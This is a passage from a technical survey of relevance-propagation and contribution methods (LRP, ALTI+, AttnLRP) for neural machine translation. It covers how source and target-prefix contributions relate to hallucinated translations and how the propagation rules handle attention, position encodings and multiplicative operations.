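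None of Tourni and Wijaya's Gujarati models reached 3 BLEU, so they could barely translate. In the two Gujarati-to-English examples in the paper, the model trained by back-translation alone ends up returning the Gujarati sentence almost unchanged. A copied sentence depends on the source about as much as any output can, yet models trained this way had the lowest source share. Two examples are not enough to show that the measure failed, but a test on models that clearly copy would be easy to run and informative.

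### Translation by large language models

The experiments above measured relevance in encoder-decoder models from 2020 to 2023. Large language models, which have since become strong translators, usually have only a decoder. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) explains that a single module processes the source and target sequences, with self-attention across both. Relevance therefore goes back through one sequence, which may also contain instructions and example translations, so the relevance of the source and the prefix may not add up to the total.

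In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) studied the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and versions of it, called Tower, that were trained further for translation. They used ALTI, which is closely related to the ALTI+ method described above, rather than LRP. Each prompt contained five example translations, and the tests covered English-German and English-Russian in both directions.

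Zaranis and colleagues divided each output from Tower into ten equal parts. The contribution of the prefix grew from part to part, and that of the source fell at the end. They note that both patterns match the earlier results for encoder-decoder models. This agreement is valuable because the architecture and the method were both different. The growth in the prefix's contribution may again partly reflect its growing number of tokens, since ALTI doesn't give negative scores either.

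The source text contributed more than any other part of the prompt throughout Tower's output. It contributed more when translating from German into English than from English into German, where the prefix's contribution grew more steeply.

The examples in the prompt complicate comparison with older models. In the models without training on parallel text, the first example contributed more than any other example in over 95% of the German-English cases. Parallel training reduced the contribution of the examples. Suppose the examples receive 60% of the total, the source 25% and the prefix 15%. The source then has 62.5% of what the source and prefix receive together, and only this 62.5% is comparable to the source share of an encoder-decoder model.

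A low source contribution can therefore mean that the model is using the examples. For Tower, it was a good sign of hallucination, mostly because its hallucinations tended to be copies of an example. For Llama-2, it predicted hallucination barely better than chance.

A more recent study, *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), does use relevance propagation. It applied the AttnLRP rules to instruction-tuned language models to measure which parts of the prompt matter for gender-neutral translation. The source tokens always contributed most, so the comparison excluded them. This result agrees with the ranking that Zaranis and colleagues found, but it doesn't show how the balance between source and prefix changes over a sentence. Neither study repeated the experiments with random prefixes or minimum risk training.

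*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest parallel to target-side word dropout. It begins with a Chinese sentence meaning "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say Sorry", which Llama-2 turned into "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." Contribution scores developed from the same family of methods as ALTI showed that the word "Sorry", once written, remained important for almost the entire output, while the corresponding source words contributed little.

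To reduce this reliance on the prefix, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on prefixes with some tokens masked and encouraged it to give similar predictions with and without the masking. They report that this and their other methods increased the source's contribution. Unlike the 2020 experiments, theirs also included a human assessment of the translations. Annotators judged new translations of 100 sentences on which the original model had done especially badly:

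| Method | Hallucination | Other error | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64 | 21 | 15 |
| Extra attention to the source | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Contrastive decoding | 26 | 20 | 54 |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 21 | 12 | 67 |
| Tuning with masked prefixes | 9 | 15 | 76 |

The comparison with the original model exaggerates the benefit. Zhang and colleagues chose the sentences because that model's translations were least similar to the source, so almost any other method would have looked better on them. Comparing the two forms of tuning is fairer, since neither tuned model's output affected which sentences were chosen. Masking reduced hallucinations from 21 to 9, which supports the idea that relying less on the prefix helps. However, the masked training also added a second prediction for each example and a new loss term.

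Contrastive decoding offers a way to measure dependence on the source without relevance scores. It runs the model with and without the source sentence and chooses the token y with the highest value of

log p(y given source and prefix) − α · log p(y given prefix alone).

The weight α is chosen and is unrelated to the alpha of the propagation rule. When α is 1, the expression equals the amount by which the source raises the token's log-probability, which is a removal effect for the whole source sentence. On two general test sets, in English-German and Chinese-English, contrastive decoding changed BLEU by no more than 0.2, so the large improvement was confined to sentences the original model had translated badly.

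## Relevance in hallucinated translations

Voita and colleagues linked hallucination to a low source share by forcing unrelated prefixes on the model. Later studies examined hallucinations that models produced without forced prefixes. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) gives an example from German-English translation. The source invites guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and breathe deeply, and the model produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The output is fluent and would suit a hotel review, but none of it translates the source.

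### Three hypotheses

Xu and colleagues compared three hypotheses about relevance in such translations:

- Low source share: the source gets less relevance than in a normal translation, and the prefix gets more. This is the hypothesis of Voita and colleagues.
- Few source words: the model relies on a small subset of the source tokens throughout. Katherine Lee and colleagues proposed this in 2018 after looking at attention weights in recurrent models.
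- Static pattern: the division of relevance among the source words hardly changes from one decoding step to the next. Xu and colleagues based this on earlier reports that attention keeps returning to the same tokens.

A translation can fit one of these hypotheses without fitting the others. The table shows three ways of dividing the source's relevance among four source words over four decoding steps. Similarity is the cosine between the relevance vectors of neighbouring steps, which is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when no source word has relevance in both steps.

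| Source relevance at each step | Average over the steps | Words with more than half of an equal share | Similarity of neighbouring steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on one word, a different one each time | 25% each | 4 of 4 | 0.12 |
| 85% on one word, always the same | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 1 of 4 | 1 |
| 25% on every word | 25% each | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The first row is roughly what word-by-word translation should look like. The second and third rows are static, but only the second is concentrated. None of these figures depends on the source share, which could be 30% or 90% in every row.

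### Small changes to the source

Hallucinations are rare, so Xu and colleagues provoked them by changing the English side of 50,000 sentence pairs from the training data of an English-Chinese base Transformer. They deleted characters with a probability of 0.1, capitalised the first letters of words with a probability of 0.1, or inserted a random token at the start of the sentence.

An automatic filter then picked out the hallucinations, using BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's translation of the original sentence had to score above 0.3 against the human translation, to show that the model could handle it. The translation of the changed sentence had to score below 0.03 against the translation of the original, and below 0.5 against the changed source, to exclude copies of the source.

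The filter left 623 pairs of normal and hallucinated translations from misspelling, 270 from capitalisation and 1,307 from insertion. In one pair, a few misspellings in a sentence about the group Republicans Abroad produced a Chinese sentence about administrators' right to delete comments. The pairing strengthens the design because both translations come from the same model and nearly the same source. Xu and colleagues then calculated relevance with Voita's rules for the first 15 output tokens.

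The source share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations, which is evidence against the low-source hypothesis. Extra source tokens can't explain much of the difference. If there were 30 source tokens and ten prefix tokens, all with equal relevance, inserting one source token would raise the source share only from 75.0% to 75.6%. Misspelled words may split into several more pieces, but most of the pairs were made by inserting a token. As with random prefixes, though, the two sets of scores are for different output words.

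The source's end-of-sentence token received 10.8% of the source relevance in hallucinations and 11.2% in normal translations. Earlier researchers had suspected that a model attending mostly to this token was ignoring the source. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins also found little support for that idea, because almost all the translations they flagged for heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token were correct.

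To measure concentration, Xu and colleagues calculated the proportion of source tokens whose average relevance exceeded a threshold. To measure how static the pattern was, they averaged relevance within windows of one to three output tokens, calculated the cosine similarity between neighbouring windows, and kept the highest result across the three window sizes. They repeated these calculations with attention weights. The table gives the difference between hallucinated and normal translations in standard deviations.

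| Measure | Type of hallucination | Relevance | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of high-scoring source tokens | Repetitive | −1.05 | −1.03 |
| Proportion of high-scoring source tokens | Other | −1.13 | +0.51 |
| Similarity between steps | Repetitive | +3.16 | +1.92 |
| Similarity between steps | Other | +2.16 | −1.10 |

The relevance scores support both the few-words hypothesis and the static-pattern hypothesis. The attention weights support them only for repetitive output, and are evidence against them for other hallucinations.

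The evidence for a static pattern is stronger than the evidence for concentration. Xu and colleagues chose the concentration threshold that gave the largest difference, which probably exaggerates that result, whereas the similarity measure has no such threshold. Repetitive output could be expected to have repetitive relevance, so the 2.16 for the other hallucinations is the most informative number in the table.

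A static pattern may also explain how a hallucination can have a high source share. To guide a translation word by word, the source has to make different output words more likely at different steps. If the same few source words receive relevance at every step, they may be raising the logits of many candidates with little effect on which one is chosen. In the small network, adding 14a to every logit raised the source share to 94% without changing any choice.

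### Detecting hallucinations from source relevance

Xu and colleagues next built a detector, a neural network with nine inputs and fewer than 400 parameters. The inputs were the relevance of the first and last few source tokens and the similarity between steps at several window sizes. They trained it on about 1,000 examples made with the same artificial changes, then tested it on translations of unaltered text.

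Three bilingual annotators labelled the test translations. They found 111 hallucinations in 408 English-Chinese translations of TED talks and 189 in 423 German-English translations of European Union law. Most of the translations were chosen for their low automatic quality scores, so hallucinations were far more common than in ordinary use.

The table reports F1 and AUC. F1 combines precision, the fraction of flagged translations that are hallucinations, with recall, the fraction of hallucinations that the detector flags. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-hallucinated translation, so random guessing would score 50%.

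| Detector | German-English F1 | German-English AUC | English-Chinese F1 | English-Chinese AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patterns | 81.2 | 91.4 | 86.4 | 96.5 |
| The same patterns in attention weights | 67.4 | 70.1 | 47.7 | 68.6 |
| LASER, which compares the meanings of two sentences | 65.0 | 89.5 | 58.9 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R, a language model trained on artificial hallucinations | 33.8 | 45.6 | 88.6 | 93.3 |
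| COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality | 71.8 | 82.4 | 48.9 | 89.4 |
| The translation model's own probability | 6.2 | 37.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 |

Only the relevance detector did well on both language pairs. Most of its success came from the inputs that measure similarity between steps. Without them, its AUC fell to 76.6 for German-English and 80.0 for English-Chinese, while removing the relevance of individual source tokens barely changed it. The static pattern therefore also appears in natural hallucinations, at least for these two models.

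The detector did not use the source share as an input. The evidence against the hypothesis that hallucinated translations have a low source share therefore comes only from the artificial changes to English sentences.

The detector raised false alarms most often for garbled translations whose phrases still corresponded to the source. It could also miss a hallucination caused by the model mistranslating a long stretch of rare words.

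Xu and colleagues also ran a small test on 10,000 ordinary news sentences, and nine of the 20 most suspicious translations were hallucinations. After they adjusted the thresholds and required LASER to flag the translation too, the combined method flagged nine translations, eight of which were hallucinations. They did not check the remaining thousands of translations, so the number of missed hallucinations is unknown.

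### Low source contribution under ALTI+

Ferrando and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the source share using ALTI+. Once the method has calculated each input's contribution to every attention block, it combines the blocks as follows:

1. For each encoder layer, make a table of how much every position contributes to every other. Multiplying the tables of successive layers gives the contribution of each source word to each encoder vector, summed over all the paths between them.
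2. For each decoder layer, calculate how much the output owes to the encoder's vectors and how much to the connection that bypasses the attention to the source. Divide the bypass's part among the prefix positions, using the contributions in the layer's attention to the prefix.
3. Work upwards through the decoder. At each layer, add the direct contribution of the source to the source content that the prefix positions already hold from the layers below.

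For example, if the source contributes 40% directly in each of two decoder layers, its total contribution after the second layer is 40% plus 40% of the remaining 60%, or 64%.

ALTI+ ends at the top decoder vector and leaves out the output weights and the softmax. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't explain a particular vocabulary item. Suppose the top vector in the small network is (h1, h2) = (3, 3), with (2, 0) coming from the source word a and (1, 3) from the earlier output word b. The vector's size is 6, and the parts from a and b lie at distances of 4 and 2 from the vector. Subtracting these distances from 6 gives raw contributions of 2 and 4. ALTI+ therefore gives 33% to a and 67% to b, whichever word the model chooses. The alpha-beta rule gives 67% to a and 33% to b for the first vocabulary item, and 0% to a and 100% to b for the second.

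This can help when comparing translations. A component that all the output weights share can't affect ALTI+, and which word was chosen can affect it only through the top vector. The drawback is that a word can contribute heavily to parts of the vector that don't affect the choice.

Ferrando and colleagues induced hallucinations in a German-English model by inserting the unknown-word token into the target prefix. They counted a continuation as a hallucination if the normal translation scored at least 20 BLEU out of 100 and the translation with the inserted token scored at most 3. The source contribution was much lower in these cases, and they conclude that the model makes little use of the source when it hallucinates.

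### Why the results differ

One difference is that the ALTI+ experiment put an unknown token in the prefix, while Xu and colleagues changed the source and let the model generate its own prefix. The unknown token alters the context whose contribution ALTI+ then compares with the source's. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their disagreement with Voita and colleagues, who used random prefixes rather than real model output.

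That can't be the whole explanation, because low source contribution also appears when nobody has changed either side. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, applied ALTI+ to natural hallucinations from a German-English model. They averaged the source contribution over all output tokens and treated a low average as a sign of hallucination. They chose ALTI+ over LRP because LRP takes more computation.

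Their data came from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, who had professional translators annotate 3,415 suspicious translations. The original count was 294 hallucinations, while Dale and colleagues count 323. In fully detached hallucinations, such as the one about the friendly staff, the source supports none of the translation's content. The table compares ALTI+ with two other detectors, with precision measured at the threshold where each detector finds 90% of the hallucinations.

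| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the output | 83.0 | 13.9% | 93.5 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5% | 98.7 | 67.4% |
| LaBSE, which compares the meanings of two sentences | 91.7 | 25.9% | 98.5 | 70.3% |

Source contribution detected fully detached hallucinations very well, with about one false alarm for every two correct detections. For hallucinations in general, it was hardly better than the model's log-probability. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging source contribution over the output makes partial hallucinations harder to detect. Scores for partial hallucinations fell into two groups, one similar to the scores for full hallucinations and the other to those for ordinary errors.

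Two features of the test may favour ALTI+. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins chose the translations that each of ten detection methods ranked most suspicious. Log-probability was one of the ten, so the data include many correct translations that it wrongly flagged. ALTI+ was not used to choose them, so its typical false alarms are probably under-represented. The average is also not adjusted for length. The source's contribution tends to fall during a translation, so an overlong output would score low regardless of its content.

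Neither point seems enough to explain an AUC of 98.7. The evidence from ALTI+ supports the low-source hypothesis for fully detached natural hallucinations. It remains unclear whether LRP would give the same result.

Ferrando and colleagues found that when a decoder layer attended more to the source's end token, more of its output came from the prefix through the residual connection. Attending to that token appears to let the layer use little of the source. ALTI+ measures the vector that a source token delivers, so a token with a near-zero vector contributes almost nothing, however much attention it gets. Voita's rules, however, may also send relevance through the attention weights to the keys, which would let such a token collect relevance.

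In the hallucinated translations that Xu and colleagues studied, relevance was unusually high at the beginning of the source, whereas in normal translations it was higher at the end. The model may have been using those first tokens as it normally uses the end token, in which case LRP would count them towards the source and ALTI+ would not. This is only a guess, but running both methods on the same 2,200 pairs would test it.

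The low source contributions also come from German-English models, while the higher source share comes from an English-Chinese one. The normal source contribution varies between languages. In a multilingual model, Ferrando and colleagues found a much lower source contribution for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than for the reverse direction. A threshold chosen for one language pair could therefore flag ordinary translations in another as hallucinations.

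Even simple detectors can change rank between data sets. Log-probability reached an AUC of 83.0 on the data that Dale and colleagues used, but the model's probability scored 37.7 in Xu and colleagues' German-English test. A value below 50 means hallucinations tended to get higher probabilities than other translations. Xu and colleagues used legal texts to test a model trained mainly on news, and they observed that faithful translations with rare words could receive low probabilities.

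### Detection from attention alone

Attention weights take less computation than ALTI+ or LRP, but they did poorly in the tests of Xu and colleagues. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) got better results from them by measuring how unusual the whole attention distribution is. They average the attention to each source token over all heads in the last decoder layer and over all output steps. One version of their detector measures the distance between the resulting distribution and a uniform one as half the sum of the absolute differences.

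For the three patterns in the table of four source words, this calculation gives 0.6 when 85% of the attention always goes to the same word, and 0 when the favoured word changes at each step or attention is equal throughout. The detector therefore responds to attention that stays concentrated on one word but misses attention that stays evenly spread.

The other version compares the average attention distribution with those of good translations of similar length. It calculates how much attention would have to move, and how far along the sentence, to turn one distribution into the other, then averages the distances to the closest matches. It may therefore not flag a translation with concentrated attention if some good translations have similar distributions. The researchers report that combining the two versions outperformed all earlier detectors based on a model's internals and was competitive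 with those that use large external models.

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) extended this analysis to all six decoder layers of the same German-English model. The useful signal was concentrated in the layers numbered L1 to L4. In L5, the scores tended to rate subtler hallucinations as less suspect than correct translations. From the first decoding step, hallucinated translations lacked a phase of exploratory attention that correct ones had. This fits the static-pattern hypothesis and suggests that the problem is present before the model has written a misleading prefix.

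The same detector did little better than chance on summaries. On 1,116 summaries of news articles, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was about 57%, compared with 50% for chance. Onyshchuk and colleagues conclude that attention reveals failures in which the model disengages from the source, but not failures that arise later in the computation, since a model can attend to the right words and still misstate what they say.

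### Symptom or cause

A detector can be accurate even if the pattern it uses does not help cause the error. Low source contribution might lead the model to write unrelated text, or it might be a by-product of an earlier failure that makes the model produce a memorised sentence, which it can do with little information from the source.

Some hallucinations have causes in the training data. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) link hallucinations that appear after small changes to the source to rare training examples that the model has memorised. They also show that specific kinds of noise in the training data can produce detached and repetitive hallucinations. Relevance computed at translation time can't identify these causes, because the backward pass covers only a single decision by a trained model.

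Xu and colleagues identified an immediate cause of the hallucinations by showing that changing a few characters or adding a token turned a good translation into a hallucination. Relevance was high at the start of the source even when the misspellings or capitals were at random positions, which suggests that it did not simply mark the tokens responsible for the failure. Averages by position can't confirm this, however, and comparing each altered token's relevance with that of its neighbours would be a better check.

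For each of 200 sentences, Dale and colleagues generated several alternative translations and kept the one with the highest source contribution. Human annotators judged 49% of the results correct, compared with 20% of the original translations, and hallucinations fell to between a third and two fifths of their former number. But this procedure only selects among finished translations and doesn't change how the model uses the source. The sentences also came from a collection of suspicious translations, so even a randomly chosen alternative might have been better than the original, and the human evaluation did not include that comparison.

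A more direct test comes from models that answer questions about images. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, calculate LRP relevance for the image and the text. At each decoding step, they adjust the model's keys and values so that the image receives a larger share. They tried several targets on questions about whether an object was in a picture, using only objects that were present:

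| Adjustment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24% |
| More relevance for random tokens | 83.35% |
| More relevance for the image | 90.44% |
| More relevance for the object's region | 92.12% |
| Less relevance for the image | 82.65% |
| Less relevance for the object's region | 79.82% |

The random control shows that the improvement depends on which tokens gain relevance, and the drop in accuracy when the object's region loses relevance supports this. The right answer in these tests was always "yes", so an adjustment that only made the model say "yes" more often would also have raised accuracy. On the full benchmark, which includes absent objects, raising the image's relevance still improved average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9%, so a bias towards "yes" can't fully explain the improvement. The random and reversed adjustments were not checked in this way.

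Allouche and Keshet also compared individual answers. In 23 cases that the adjustment corrected, the image's share of relevance rose by 0.121 on average, compared with 0.031 in 11 cases that stayed wrong. But in the corrected cases, the scores before and after the adjustment explain different answers, so part of the larger rise may come from the change of answer.

Experimenters also can't set relevance directly, and this experiment changed the keys and values instead. It shows that changes chosen to raise the image's relevance can prevent errors, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. It does not show that low relevance caused the original errors, because the changes may have helped in ways the relevance scores do not capture.

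## Later rules for attention

Allouche and Keshet calculated relevance with AttnLRP, a set of rules from 2024 that treats attention differently from Voita's. Voita and colleagues did not specify how to divide relevance between the two factors of a product, and every attention layer contains such products. For the position it is updating, the layer computes

o = Σ A(i) · v(i), with the sum running over every position i it can draw on.

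Here v(i) is the value at position i and A(i) is the attention weight. A word can affect o by changing the values, which are the content that attention passes on, or by changing the weights, which determine how much of each value reaches o. The basic rule can divide the relevance of o among the terms of the sum, but it does not determine how to split each term's share between the weight and the value. The softmax also makes the weights sum to 1, so one weight can increase only if others decrease.

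A version of the small network with attention shows the difficulty. The decoder attends to two source words, a = 2 as before and a new word c. The attention value is 2a = 4 for a and 0 for c. The earlier output word b = 1 supplies the query, whose match score is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 with a and 0 with c, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The chosen word's logit is then 0.75 · 4 + 0.25 · 0 = 3.

Neither b nor c supplies any content, but both affect the logit. Setting b to zero makes both match scores zero, which divides the attention evenly and lowers the logit to 2. Deleting c sends all the attention to a and raises the logit to 4.

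### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Attention is then an ordinary linear layer with the weights A(i), and the basic rule gives each value

R(v(i)) = R(o) · A(i) · v(i) / o.

Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It applies the signal rule that Arras and colleagues used for gates, treating the attention weight as the gate, so the queries and keys receive no relevance. In the example, a receives all of the relevance, 3, and b and c receive none.

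A word that matters only because it directs attention to other words therefore gets zero relevance from that layer. It may still get some through other layers or the residual connection. In the "York" example, suppose "New" matters because it directs the decoder's attention to the rest of the city's name in the source. CP-LRP would give all the relevance from that attention step to "niuyue" and none to "New".

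This choice also increases the relevance that the decoder's attention passes to the source, because no relevance returns to the prefix through the query. The earlier example of the leak to the encoder showed this effect.

The main advantage of Ali and colleagues' rules for attention and layer normalisation is that they lose little relevance. In tests on a sentiment classifier and a classifier of handwritten digits, the sum of the input scores was close to the model's output, with small differences that Ali and colleagues attributed to bias terms. With plain input times gradient, the sums for the digit classifier were almost anticorrelated with the output.

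The results give less support to the attention rule than to the normalisation rule. One test added words to a blank sentence in order of relevance and measured how quickly the classifier recovered its answer. On a set of film reviews, input times gradient scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the normalisation rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908.

### Splitting relevance between weights and values

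*AttnLRP* objects that CP-LRP can't explain anything that happens in the queries and keys. Its own rule divides the relevance of each product equally between the factors:

R(v(i)) = R(A(i)) = ½ · R(o) · A(i) · v(i) / o.

With real vectors, each attention weight multiplies many value coordinates, so its relevance is the sum over all of them. This relevance then passes through the softmax to the match scores. If x(i) is the match score at position i, the rule is

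R(x(i)) = x(i) · [R(A(i)) − A(i) · Σ R(A(m))], with the sum running over every position m.

The bracket is the difference between the relevance a weight received and what it would have received if relevance were divided in proportion to attention. If all the values are the same, the brackets are zero and no relevance passes back to the match scores, which makes sense because moving attention between identical values doesn't change the output. Finally, each match score is a sum of products of query and key coordinates, and the rule again splits each product's relevance equally between its two factors.

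In the example, the value of a and the weight on a each get a relevance of 1.5. The softmax passes 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1.5), or about 0.4, to the match score of a. Half of that goes through the query to b, and half goes through the key to a.

| | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Fall in the logit after removal | 3 | 1 | −1 | |

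AttnLRP gives b a positive score, but at 0.2 it is far below the removal effect of 1. The missing 1.1 of relevance stays in the softmax. *AttnLRP* assigns it to the softmax's built-in bias, described earlier, but the effect on the words' shares is the same as if it had been lost. Dividing each word's score by the 1.9 that reached the words gives shares of 89% for a and 11% for b.

The researchers let the softmax keep this relevance partly for numerical reasons. The 2021 Taylor rule distributes it equally, which can give relevance to a match score of exactly zero. The basic rule must then divide by zero at the next step down. When the researchers tried this on a Llama-2 model, the scores exploded and the heat map looked like random noise. But they used their own rules in the other layers, so this wasn't a test of Voita's full method, whose positive-only rule would not divide by that zero.

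AttnLRP can still assign too little relevance to a word that directs attention, especially when that word has a decisive effect on where attention goes. If the match score of a were 10 instead of 1.1, almost all the attention would go to a and the logit would be about 4. Setting b to zero would halve the logit. But the softmax is so flat at this score that it passes back less than a thousandth of a unit of relevance, and b gets half of that. *AttnLRP* acknowledges that a saturated softmax blocks relevance, but notes that relevance can still travel through the values. This keeps the explanation from collapsing, but b receives none of that relevance because it contributes nothing to the values.

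The relevance AttnLRP gives c depends on the general level of the match scores. Suppose all source words share a component that makes both keys larger by 1. The match scores become 2.1 and 1, but the attention weights and the logit stay the same. AttnLRP now gives c about −0.2, correctly marking it as a distraction, and raises a to 1.9. CP-LRP gives c zero in both cases because c's value is zero. It would also give a score close to zero to an attention sink that delivers an almost empty vector.

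### Relevance as a modified gradient

The gradient of a logit is the list of its slopes with respect to the inputs, and multiplying each input by its slope is the simplest way to divide a score. Ali and colleagues write this as a propagation rule, so that one can compare it with LRP layer by layer. If y(j) is an output of a layer and x(i) an input, the rule is

R(x(i)) = Σ [slope of y(j) with respect to x(i)] · x(i) / y(j) · R(y(j)), with the sum running over every output j.

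In a linear layer, the slope is the connection weight, so this is the basic rule with epsilon at zero. An active ReLU has a slope of 1 and an output equal to its input, so relevance passes through unchanged. This is why the two methods agree on ReLU networks, as noted in the first section. They agree even with bias terms if each bias absorbs its share of the relevance, but then the scores do not add up to the logit.

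LRP and input times gradient no longer agree when the network uses activation functions other than the ReLU. For example, GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, turns an input of 1 into about 0.84 and has a slope of about 1.08 at that input. Input times gradient would therefore pass back 1.08 · 1/0.84, or 129% of the relevance, while LRP passes back 100%.

Input times gradient also fails to preserve the total when factors are multiplied. For A · v, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives the whole product, so the total doubles. In the attention example, input times gradient gives 3.8 to a and 0.8 to b, which add up to 4.6 instead of 3. Ali and colleagues show that the excess is twice the attention-weighted covariance between the match scores and the values. The excess is large when attention goes to positions with unusual values, which is presumably when attention matters most.

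Since LRP departs from the gradient at only a few operations, a program can calculate it by running ordinary automatic differentiation with changed slopes and multiplying by the input at the end. For AttnLRP, the changes are as follows:

| Operation | Slope in the ordinary gradient | Slope in the modified gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Connection weight | Same |
| Activation function g | g′(x) | g(x)/x |
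| Product of weight and value, or of query and key | The other factor | Half the other factor |
| Softmax | Its true slope | Same |
| Layer normalisation | Includes changes in the standard deviation | Treats the standard deviation as constant |

CP-LRP sets the slope of the product of attention weight and value to zero with respect to the weight, and keeps the ordinary slope, without halving it, with respect to the value. In code, a single call that detaches the weights from the gradient calculation does both.

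Because of this shortcut, explaining one output word takes about as long as one training-style backward pass, regardless of the number of tokens. Measuring removal effects requires a separate forward pass for each token. LXT, the code library for *AttnLRP*, also has a version that applies the propagation rules explicitly, which the documentation describes as slow. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the modified gradient to explain forecasts and averages the absolute scores over many cases to estimate how strongly a forecast depends on each input.

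The shortcut also makes it easy to apply only some of the changes. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early code for CP-LRP used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and had none for the activation functions in the feed-forward networks. In a model with GELU, this code would have passed on the 129% in the example above. Two studies that report using CP-LRP may therefore have calculated relevance differently.

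### The same function with different scores

Equal splitting has a consequence that *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* demonstrates with three numbers. Let y = x1 · x2 · x3, with values of 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. A program can multiply the first two numbers and then the third, or multiply the last two and then the first. Splitting the relevance of 24 in half at each multiplication gives:

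| Order of multiplication | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 · x2) · x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x1 · (x2 · x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The two programs compute the same function, so their slopes are the same, and setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the output by 24 in both. Yet x3 looks twice as important as x1 under the first order and half as important under the second.

An explanation method is implementation invariant if it gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Earlier researchers had shown that LRP lacks this property when ReLUs are rearranged, and the three-factor example extends the result to products. Plain input times gradient has the property. It gives each factor 24 in either order, but these scores add up to 72. Halving the scores at each multiplication brings the total back to 24 but makes them depend on the order.

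The paper also tests the effect in a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The network uses attention without a softmax, so it can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first. With the same weights, both orders gave the same outputs, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Removal effects and Integrated Gradients scores were identical for both.

It is less clear how much this matters for explaining one fixed network. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so a program can't regroup them this way. The order of operations is also arguably part of how the model reached its output, and a faithful explanation should reflect that process. Comparing the explanations of two sentences can still be informative if the same code produced both.

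However, an input's importance should not depend on a choice that never changes the output. x1's share is 25% in one program and 50% in the other, but its causal influence is the same in both, so neither figure measures that influence. AttnLRP's rule for a product of N factors gives each factor 1/N of the relevance, so a program that treated the three-way product as a single operation would give 8 to each. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* similarly suggests propagating relevance through larger blocks of attention at once, but does not develop a rule for doing so.

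For translation, the problem seems to me most serious for the source share. An arbitrary split will often affect two source words in similar ways, because they usually reach the output through the same kinds of operation. But the source and the prefix take different routes through the decoder's attention to the source, so the convention for dividing a product's relevance between its factors moves relevance between the source and the prefix in every sentence.

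### Relevance for positions

*Revisiting LRP* adds rules for a Transformer's positional encoding. It treats each input as a pair, the word's embedding and its position, and scores them separately. When the model adds a position vector to the embedding, as the original Transformer does, the paper applies the basic rule to the sum. If the word contributes 3 to a coordinate and the position contributes 1, the rule splits a relevance of 2 into 1.5 for the word and 0.5 for the position.

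Many recent language models use rotary position encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Every layer applies this rotation, so each layer has its own position score, calculated from half the relevance of the rotated queries and half that of the rotated keys. This rule requires relevance to reach the queries and keys, so it can extend AttnLRP but not CP-LRP.

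The paper tests its rules on fine-tuned classifiers, an image model, and language models including LLaMA 3, and reports significantly better explanations than AttnLRP's. In some cases, the position scores alone did better than earlier methods. This is plausible for tasks that depend on word order, such as translation.

The method's last step conflicts with its stated aim of conserving relevance, because it adds up only the positive scores for each token. If a coordinate is the sum of 3 from the word and −2 from the position, and has a relevance of 2, the basic rule gives them 6 and −4. Keeping only the 6 triples the relevance. The results may be useful for ranking tokens, but they can't be read as portions of a logit.

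In a model that adds position vectors at the input, the extra rule need not change the source share. The word and position scores belong to the same token, so adding them together before dropping negative scores gives the token's original total. The rule separates the contribution of a word's meaning from that of its position, which could help explain errors in word order.

### Rules for individual operations

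Most LRP programs have a rule for each type of layer, so a new architecture needs new code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their program, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that a deep-learning library keeps for calculating gradients.

This record often lacks numbers that LRP needs. For c = a + b, both slopes are 1 whatever the values of a and b, so the library does not store a and b, but a propagation rule needs them to divide the relevance of c. DynamicLRP handles this with a placeholder called a promise. The program continues down the record until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then divides the relevance of c and carries the results down the path it has already covered.

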